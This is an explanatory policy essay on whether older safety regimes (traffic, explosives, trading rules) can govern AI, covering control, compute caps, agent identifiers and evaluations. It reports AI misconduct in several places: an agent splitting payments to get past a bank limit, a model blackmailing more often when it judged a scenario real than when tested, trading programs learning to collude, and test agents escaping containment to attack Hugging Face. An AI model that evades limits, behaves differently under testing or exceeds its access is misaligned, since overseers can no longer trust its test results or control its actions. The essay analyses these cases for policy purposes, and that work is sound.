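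Another objection is that making an AI developer pay for all the harm its product causes might lead it to abandon products that would do more good than harm. A blasting contractor's customer pays for most of what the work is worth, but an AI developer may capture only a small part of the value of, say, a medical discovery that someone makes with its model. Governments could subsidize such products, but they would have to know which ones deserved it.

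The EU has taken a narrower approach in a revised directive that treats software, including AI, as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury or property damage without proving negligence, but they must show that the product was defective, which a neighbour of a blasting site does not have to do. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume there was one. The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

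## What changes when the regulated system can learn and plan?

Vehicles, explosives and ordinary trading programs do not respond to the rules that govern them. TNT explodes the same way whatever the distance to the nearest house. A car doesn't brake differently because an inspector is watching, unless an engineer has programmed it to. If Knight Capital had put a working limit in front of its router, the old code would have kept sending orders for the limit to reject.

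A capable AI agent may take the rule into account. In the earlier example, an agent pays a small company's suppliers, and the bank rejects any payment above £5,000. If a supplier sends a bill for £12,000, a fixed program would try to pay it, fail and report an error. An agent looking for a way to finish the job might send three payments of £4,000, which the bank would accept. It could do this without being hostile or being told to evade the limit. The daily limit of £20,000 would still work, because splitting a bill doesn't change the total.

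The ability to learn and plan is a more serious objection to the comparison than speed is. An engineer can set limits in advance for a system that is too fast to supervise, provided it keeps behaving as it did when the limits were chosen. If the system can work out what a limit covers, the engineer also has to anticipate how it might get around that limit. And if it can work out when it is being checked, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

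### Thinking faster and thinking better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a machine that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster, from one that is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals. His example of the faster machine is a simulated brain running 10,000 times as fast as a living one, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

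Speed bumps and trading halts give regulators more time, which helps if a system merely thinks faster than people but is not much use if nobody can understand its plans. Officials can hold back a faster system's actions for a month and follow its reasoning step by step. If a system thinks better than they do, they might study a plan for a year and still not see why it works or what else it would do.

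Trading programs are extremely fast but barely intelligent, so the success of trading rules is good evidence that people can regulate fast systems but weak evidence that they can regulate intelligent ones.

Speed and quality superintelligence may not stay separate. Bostrom also describes a collective form, in which many lesser minds work together, and he thinks any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants caps on the computation used for AI, combines all three in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He writes that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, keep far more information in mind at once, and form larger and more effective groups.

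### Power and control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who argued against licensing AI developers, think power matters, rather than intelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of those tools.

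Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. But people would lose control only if greater capability gave AI systems more power and the systems then used that power against human interests. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give the systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the first step by limiting the power a system has, however capable it is.

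They don't see speed as a major problem because, they argue, few tasks need superhuman reactions. When a task does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part while people keep control of the whole.

On their account, people wrongly treat control as a choice between trusting the AI's own values and approving everything it does. They think a company that insisted on approving everything could lose out to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor list many methods in between:

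- Auditors can assess a system before a company uses it, and again at intervals.
- Monitoring can alert a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour.
- A fail-safe can return the system to a safe state when it malfunctions.
- "Least privilege", a principle from cybersecurity, gives a system access only to what its job requires.
- Designers can make actions reversible wherever possible.
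- Simpler and more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones.

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its job requires, is the best answer here to the problem of a clever agent. If the payments agent can't change its list of approved accounts, the list works whether or not anyone understands the agent's reasoning. But someone has to decide what the job requires. An agent that maintains a company's software needs wide access to be useful, and it may be able to do serious damage with that same access.

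*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that intelligence and power are harder to separate than the two suggest. The most powerful people aren't always the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, and an AI system could do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI will not be meaningfully more intelligent than people who use AI. The reply objects that this is true by construction, since every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it.

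The main example in the reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and argued for years that they could beat the best computer playing alone. According to the reply, the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because it rewards fast calculation. The reply's counterexample is predicting protein structures, where the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent accuracy after human efforts had stalled at around 40 per cent, even without time pressure. This suggests that people have important limits besides speed. It is weaker evidence about power, because predicting a protein's shape doesn't give a program any control over the world.

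Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expected AI not to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks doubtful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an estimate by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models could match the best human forecasters by mid-2027.

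There is also some evidence against the second. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so the result does not strictly refute them. But they also wrote that AI would be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, and those fears now look better founded.

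The two sides also disagree about whether tests would reveal a dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations would not trust an AI with important decisions until it had done well at lesser ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they say, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

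A trial should catch a careless system, but a system that can recognise the trial might pass it. In an experiment reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a model's inner workings, use other AI systems to look for signs of deception, and rely on protections outside the model if both methods fail. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), favours making society more resilient over extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies can release. *AI is Not Normal Technology* doubts that engineers will solve deception easily, because models have largely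 become harder to interpret as they have grown more capable.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre goes further in *Control Inversion*, where he argues that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligent system. He defines control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

This is a stricter standard than some existing regimes meet. Nobody can override or shut down an explosion, but quantity-distance rules still protect people by setting boundaries. Aguirre's case therefore depends on his view that boundaries would not hold against a superintelligent system, because it would be faster and better at strategy than the people trying to contain it.

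He thinks people could not meaningfully control even a system with good goals, because they could not keep up with it. He compares its supervisor to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the rest of the company. In what feels to the executive like an eight-hour day, each employee would do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks, so a report would be out of date before the executive finished reading it.

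Speed alone can't support this conclusion, because trading programs outpace their managers by far more than fifty to one and limits set in advance still keep them under control. The executive's difficulty is that the employees know more, may have different goals and can find ways around any limit. This is an argument about intelligence, and Aguirre's conclusion depends on it being true of AI.

Aguirre also argues that competition will push companies to give AI systems more authority and to weaken the controls on them. We can assess this argument without settling what superintelligence could do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. They cite driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise or Uber. But they also recognise that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its permit, through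 a regulator's decision rather than market pressure.

A company can also give up control without meaning to. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to expect chief executives to leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who always took the AI's advice would keep the legal authority but do little of the deciding. Aguirre makes a similar point when he writes that AI would "absorb power" rather than grant it.

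*Precedents for the Unprecedented* makes a historical argument for pessimism like *Aguirre's*. It argues that when a much smarter and better organised newcomer arrives, it usually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself, and formal checks stop mattering. The argument has some merit, but AI developers build the newcomer and decide what it can access, at least at first, which the weaker side in such histories has rarely done.

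### People game rules too

Regulators have always dealt with people who understand the rules and look for ways around them. Companies employ tax lawyers to do this, traders study an exchange's rules for anything they can exploit, and firms lobby to change rules they dislike, yet companies and traders can still be governed.

A regulatory regime can recover after a company has gamed it, as happened with Volkswagen. For about six years, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that gamed emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road instead of in a laboratory, and in 2014 they reported pollution many times the legal limit. Regulators pressed the company until it admitted what it had done. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, and two employees went to prison in the United States.

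The researchers succeeded because they tested the cars in a way the software did not detect. Inspectors could likewise make AI tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. But Volkswagen's software checked for a few fixed signs of a test, such as how the driver turned the steering wheel, while an AI agent may detect signs that its developers never considered.

Other reasons enforcement works on people apply to AI to varying degrees. Fear of prison does not restrain software, though fines and liability can still give its developer a reason to be careful. A large fraud usually involves many people, any of whom may report it, but it is unclear whether copies of an AI model would ever report each other. Investigators are also roughly as clever as the people they investigate. The comparison with firms remains useful if AI tools let investigators keep up with the systems they inspect, as Narayanan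 and Kapoor expect, but not if investigators fall far behind.

### Programs that learn to collude

Financial markets allow a more direct test of what learning changes, because a learning program can replace an ordinary one while the exchange and its rules stay the same. A person writes the strategy for an ordinary trading program. A program that uses reinforcement learning tries different actions, records the profit from each and gradually favours the most profitable, so its developers choose the goal but not the resulting strategy.

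*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examined whether AI trading programs would learn to collude. In its model market, a few speculators know something about what an asset is really worth, while other people trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price. The same speculators trade a new asset in each round.

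A simplified example shows why speculators might hold back from buying. Suppose two of them learn that a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy will raise the price by one cent. Both pay the final price.

| What they do | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 each | 80 cents | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 30,000 each | 60 cents | $18,000 each |
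| One holds back, the other cheats | 30,000 and 45,000 | 75 cents | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Each trader earns more when both hold back, but either could gain another $2,250 by cheating. The other can detect this because the price rises by 75 cents instead of 60. If both then go back to competing, the cheater earns $2,000 less per round than when both held back, so after two rounds it has lost more than it gained. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. It fails when other people's trades move the price so much that neither trader can tell whether the other cheated.

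Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

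Here α is the weight each program gives to its latest experience, and ρ is the weight it gives to future profit. The programs first explore at random, then increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They cannot communicate and have no information about whom they are trading against.

The programs still learned to earn more than they would have by competing. When prices were informative, they developed something close to a price-trigger strategy, trading cautiously as long as prices responded moderately to the asset's value and aggressively after a strong response.

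Dou and colleagues found that when prices were noisier, the programs reached a similar outcome by mistake. An aggressive purchase does badly if other people happen to buy at the same time and push up the price. The program then lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops choosing it, so it never corrects the estimate, even though the bad result was due to luck. If an action does unusually well, the program keeps choosing it until the estimate comes back down. Over time, the programs give up too many aggressive strategies. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

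A system can get around a rule without knowing that the rule exists. These programs relied on tables of estimates. They had no concept of a rule and were far from able to scheme against their supervisors, but they still produced the problem that Chesterman described in price-fixing cases, where investigators find no agreement to prosecute. Pre-trade controls would not help either, because these programs profited by trading less.

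Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper itself denies there was one. This is a reasonable objection to the word, especially when the programs were just making the same mistake. But the harm remains, because prices still reflected less of what the speculators knew.

It is less clear how often this would happen in a real market. The experiment used simple programs, and a newcomer that had not learned to hold back might take some of their profit. But Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that Q-learning programs setting prices for goods learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish rivals that undercut them. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) found that language models also settled on high prices, and that small changes to their instructions affected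 the prices they set.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that, in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, so the result is only suggestive.

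Programs that plan ahead may find other strategies. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a study by Dou of learning programs with explicit planning. When many other traders bought because prices were rising, the programs learned to create bubbles and profit from them. In an earlier study of programs without planning, some failed to coordinate, which steadied prices, and others learned to ride bubbles together.

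Aldridge and Krawciw argue that existing checks depend on a program behaving consistently between approvals, which a program that keeps learning does not do. They want firms to review the goal they give a program as carefully as any risk limit, and to continuously compare its behaviour with what they approved. The comparison would help catch a program that changes after approval, but would be less likely to catch one that had already learned to hold back during testing, because its behaviour would look stable.

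Many firms seem to have no formal policy for governing the AI they use. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported such a policy. Some of the others may have relied on their general risk policies.

The similarity of trading programs may also matter more to a market than their intelligence. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that AI's effect on financial stability depends heavily on how varied the agents are, how closely their actions are connected and how much supervisors can see. Gong's argument is mostly theoretical, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* provides an example. In that study, three language models each sold their entire holding after being shown a fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, the headline caused a crash every time. The trading pause that American exchanges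 use for large companies' shares did not start in any of the 300 runs with the headline, although no agent was trying to avoid it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

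In August, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published its findings on a test involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. A person who spent ten seconds on each message or file would need nearly five working weeks to look through them all.

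METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. This is unusually direct evidence for the objection that AI agents may respond to the rules that apply to them. Knight's router could not have investigated the limits on its own trading. But motives are hard to establish even for people, and METR's wording was cautious.

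Nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery, compared with Knight's 45 minutes. The delays had different causes. Knight's staff saw almost at once that something was wrong, whereas OpenAI's staff did not know for more than a week that the problem was theirs. An exchange can identify the firm that sent each order, but a website's operators often can't tell who is behind an attack.

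Anthropic's incidents may have taken longer to come to light. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The announcement therefore came at least three months after the earliest tests, although Anthropic may have known about some of the break-ins sooner.

*Who May Command?* (Nguyen 2026) attributes the incidents disclosed in July mainly to failures of configuration and containment, which also commonly cause accidents with conventional software. The incidents did not require superhuman cunning. The agents were taking hacking tests, so their attempts to hack were unsurprising. Better isolation, which the principle of least privilege would recommend, might have kept them away from outside systems. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the right controls exist, but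 two of the leading AI developers had not applied them well enough.

People eventually stopped the agents, and investigators reconstructed much of what had happened at Hugging Face. The incidents show that a kill switch may go unused for days because nobody knows there is a reason to press it. They do not show that an AI system can resist a determined attempt to shut it down.

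## Where could rules for AI be applied and tested?

Officials enforce the older rules at control points that an activity has to pass through. Drivers need public roads, where police can read their number plates. Explosives dealers need licensed stores, which inspectors can enter. Trading programs need a broker and an exchange, and either can refuse an order.

AI has several possible control points, but each of them misses something:

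| Control point | What officials could learn there | What they could stop | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How a company trains, tests and uses its own models | Training or release | Small or foreign developers, and models already released |
| Data centres and chips | Who has how much computing power | Large training runs and large services | Small sites and very efficient models |
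| Hosted services | Who uses a model, and for what | A customer's access | Models that people run themselves |
| Sectors such as banking and medicine | What an AI system does in one kind of work | Its use in that work | Unregulated work, and harm during development |

### Developers and hosted services

A rule for developers can cover everything a company does with AI, including work it never sells. A rule about customers would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. California's SB 53 partly does this by tying its fullest duties to a company's revenue, which is much easier to establish than a model's abilities. But a small firm could still build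 something dangerous, especially if it started from a model released by a larger firm.

Most people use the leading models over the internet, on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The host can read requests, limit use and close accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers, whom it later linked to the Chinese state, were using its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed their accounts, but they had already broken into a few of the organisations. The hackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless, and had told the model they worked for a security company.

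If the hackers had spread those tasks over several services, no single host would have seen the whole operation. The websites an agent visits have even less information. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the company running an agent can generally see everything the agent produces, while a website sees only its own dealings with the agent.

### Computing power as a quantity limit

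Developers can copy data and software endlessly, but chips are physical objects that someone must possess, according to the University of Cambridge's summary of a report by 19 experts. The experts also recommend hardware as a control point because so few companies supply it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of these chips.

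Lawmakers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 (1 followed by 15 zeros) of them a second. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 of these chips take about a month to perform 10^25 operations and more than nine months to perform 10^26.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
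| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | 10^26 | Vetoed in 2024 |

These rules require developers of models above the threshold to assess risks, publish a safety policy or report incidents, but none of them bans a model for being above it. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk", although the developer can dispute this and the European Commission can also put smaller models in this category.

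Compute thresholds are attractive, according to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, officials can check it afterwards, and small companies and universities fall well below it. An inspector can use the weight of explosives in a store in much the same way. However, engineers can predict the damage from a given weight of explosives, whereas nobody can calculate what a model trained with 10^26 operations will do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records proposals for thresholds as low as 10^21, a hundred-thousandth of California's figure. Experts on explosives also disagree about acceptable distances, but by far less.

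The bigger difficulty is that a pound of TNT is no more powerful than it was a century ago, whereas developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the computation needed after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, cites an image-recognition study in which g was 2.5. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10^26 operations today. Its last column assumes 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed.

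| Years from now | Operations needed for the same performance | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| 2.5 | 10^25 | 10 months |
| 5 | 10^24 | 1 month |

After two and a half years, a company could match today's model with a tenth of the computation that makes California's law apply. Language models may have improved slightly faster. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At those rates, a tenfold saving takes between 17 months and almost four years.

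Lowering the compute threshold to cover more efficient models would also cover less efficient ones that are no more dangerous than before. Companies are also spending more on training, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. The same threshold can become too low for ordinary models and too high for unusually efficient ones. LawAI recommends regular updates for this reason, and SB 53 provides for an annual review.

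Computation after training also matters. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that companies have turned to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation before it answers. Two models with the same training can therefore perform very differently, but a threshold based on training alone treats them alike.

Efficiency also makes violations harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what inspectors could detect if countries agreed to limit training. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, but the result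 is plausible because smaller sites can use less conspicuous cooling equipment.

Sales records help more. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. They conclude that governments could probably keep track of new chips, because so few factories make them, and that as thresholds are lowered, finding existing chips would be the first step to fail. The figures in the table suggest that a site too small to notice today could train a model to match a current 10^26 model within a few years.

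### Speed limits for AI

Some proposals would go beyond reporting by banning models above a certain size and limiting how fast a model can run. Aguirre proposes both. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for avoiding human extinction from AI, sets the same limit on total computation but a lower limit on speed. The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* |
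|---|---|---|
| Ban above this total | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban above this speed | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Closer oversight above this total | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Closer oversight above this speed | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |

Aguirre's speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running at full speed, and the one in *A Narrow Path* to about 10,000. A system would take 116 days to perform 10^27 operations at Aguirre's limit and more than three years at the lower one, which would give officials much longer to notice.

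Aguirre wants caps on computation because he believes people could not control a superintelligent system. He accepts that computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but officials can measure it, and he thinks a hard cap would probably prevent a runaway increase in AI capability. When he proposed a cap of 10^27, no model had reached it. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing four- or fivefold a year, so some models may have reached it since.

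The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* explain how to count computation. For each output, the developer adds up every calculation that could have affected it, including training. If a small model learned from a larger model's outputs, the larger model's training counts too. The speed is the computation added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. Because the count covers a whole system, a company could not get around the limit by connecting many small models.

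The chips would help enforce the rules. A large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, and would stop when its permission ran out. The governor could also check a chip's location by sending it a message that only that chip could sign. A signal can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.

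Even the lower speed limit would leave AI agents far faster than people. Producing a token (a word or part of one) takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses, parameters being the numbers adjusted during training. At 10^20 operations a second, a model that uses a trillion parameters per token could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for half a million copies to work together at 100 tokens a second each. Real systems are less efficient, but even a tenth of that would be 50,000 copies.

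On the same assumptions, the 1,200 agents in METR's account of the Hugging Face test would have used less than 0.25% of Aguirre's limit. They might have needed a licence under *A Narrow Path*, but neither ban would have stopped them. These caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. A limit on actions, such as ten payments an hour, is a much more direct way to keep agents slow enough to supervise.

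Sources also disagree about whether the technology is ready. Aguirre says current chips already have the features needed for a first version, and compares them to the security hardware that locks a stolen phone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering and enforcement "do not yet exist at governance grade". Both could be right, since hardware that stops a phone thief may not stop a government with a laboratory and several years to break it.

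Aguirre also acknowledges that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules. He estimates that reaching his lower speed threshold takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips but only about 100 of its newer B200s. He adds that better algorithms might require tighter caps or eventually make computation irrelevant, and that people would object to the surveillance. The caps could also delay useful discoveries. In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that people would lose little because specialised tools would remain legal, but he calls slower progress against disease "a real cost".

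### Copies that nobody can recall

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. A fast home connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. Copying the model costs almost nothing, even though training it may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, study and modify them. The developer can't then recall the model as a carmaker recalls a car. Even in the slow Takata recall, the manufacturers had a list of vehicles, and a mechanic could confirm each repair. Nobody has a complete list of who has downloaded a model, and a person who promises to delete it may have another copy. Weights may also spread when a developer releases them only to approved users. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of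 its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it, and they can remove the old version's protections with a little extra training. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on which models companies can release, similar to those on details of nuclear weapons and explosives. He recognises that this is in tension with another of his aims, stopping a few companies or governments from controlling AI. Open models also let independent researchers examine what they are using.

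In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of the leading ones open, had lagged American models by an average of seven months. The estimates measure different things, but both suggest that a regulator who finds a dangerous ability in a closed model may have less than a year before people can download a model with a similar ability.

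That time is still useful, because software companies could repair the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. A released model also still needs chips to run on. The largest models need expensive servers, so cloud companies can refuse some customers, but they can do little about smaller models that run on a single computer.

### Number plates for agents

A number plate works because the state issues it and keeps a register of owners, and because police can stop a car that doesn't have one. Chan and colleagues consider a counterpart for AI agents, an identifier that shows websites and other agents whether they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. They also discuss real-time monitoring and activity logs. They want more research on privacy and the concentration of power before anyone adopts these measures.

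By 2026 companies had built part of this system. Some agents sign their requests with a secret key, and websites can check the signature with a public one. An internet standards group is working on a common method. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can access. Since August, the EU has required AI systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Unlike a number plate, this disclosure doesn't identify the owner. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general register of agents.

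Companies disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent posed as a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Amazon benefits when people visit its site themselves, because they see its advertisements, but it also can't apply a rule about agents unless it can recognise them.

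An agent can also start other agents, which would need identifiers too, but Chan and colleagues write that nobody has a reliable way to detect when this happens. Criminals would leave identifiers off their agents, as they leave number plates off cars, and the internet has no equivalent of a police officer who can pull over a car without plates.

Attaching the identifier outside the agent's control would help. A company could send all its agents' traffic through a gateway that labels every request. With such labels, Hugging Face might have been able to identify whose agents were attacking it and tell OpenAI at once. This would have worked only if the agents could not reach the internet by another route, but the attack began when agents escaped an environment meant to contain them.

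### Crash tests and AI evaluations

Control points are useful only if officials know what to check there. In the US government's frontal crash rating, a car carrying two dummies hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles an hour, and sensors measure the forces on the dummies' heads, chests and other body parts. The hazard is familiar, the method is public, and two laboratories should get similar results from the same model.

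Crash tests can also miss weaknesses in a car's design. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which only a corner of the car's front hits the barrier. Just three of the first 11 cars earned a good or acceptable rating, although most cars did well in the older test. But engineers could add the new test without redefining a crash.

AI evaluations have to cover a much less definite range of behaviour. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and estimates how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the estimate was about three and a half minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks.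 METR could write longer tasks, but it would have to pay an expert for days of work on each attempt, and models might outgrow the new tasks just as quickly.

An evaluation can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, marks a model's answer by running tests on the code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them, about 16 per cent of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which could make scores too low. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training, which could make their scores too high. In September Epoch AI rated the benchmark "flawed".

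Even a well-made evaluation is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model may fail only because the testers gave it the wrong instructions or too few tools. Chan and colleagues note that testing before release does not account for what users do later, such as training the model further or connecting it to other services. Crash tests would have a similar problem if owners could easily replace a car's engine after it was tested. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggested.

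Regulators can test AI more easily for a particular use than for everything a model might do. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Because the software can't send emails or write code, nobody has to test it for those abilities. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87 per cent of those who had more than mild disease and 90 per cent of those who did not. A doctor can compare those figures with the alternatives, including no eye examination at all.

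The same approach could work for an agent with a narrow job. A bank could test a payments agent with duplicate invoices, altered account details and bills above the limit, then repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model. The bank's regulator already has the power to inspect the bank and stop it from using the agent.

Rules of this kind work less well for an agent that does many jobs. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that offers both financial and legal services, which different regulators usually oversee. Each regulator could approve its own part without anyone testing what the agent does when it combines them. Sector regulators also have little authority over a model before it is deployed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing at OpenAI.

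## Can AI regulation wait for accidents, as the earlier regimes did?

Officials who can't test everything an AI model might do could instead wait for an accident, then write rules to prevent a repeat. Most of the law on cars, explosives and automated trading developed after people had died or lost money. But in two of the three cases, officials had started work on new rules before the accident that people now connect with those rules.

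### How long the earlier laws took

| Technology | Start of wide use | Law | Delay | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US motor vehicles | 1913 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 | 53 years | About 1.5 million deaths |
| Dynamite in Britain | 1867 | Explosives Act, 1875 | 8 years | 129 deaths from explosives in England and Wales in 1868–70 alone |
| US high-frequency trading | 2007 | Market Access Rule, 2010 | 3 years | The Flash Crash |
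| US high-frequency trading | 2007 | Consolidated Audit Trail, adopted in 2012, with firms reporting from 2020 | 13 years | The Flash Crash and Knight Capital's failure |

The delays depend on the start dates, which are partly a matter of judgement. For cars, 1913 is the first year Americans registered more than a million vehicles, according to FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Counting from 1925, when they registered 20 million, would cut the delay to 41 years. States regulated drivers long before the 1966 Act set national design standards.

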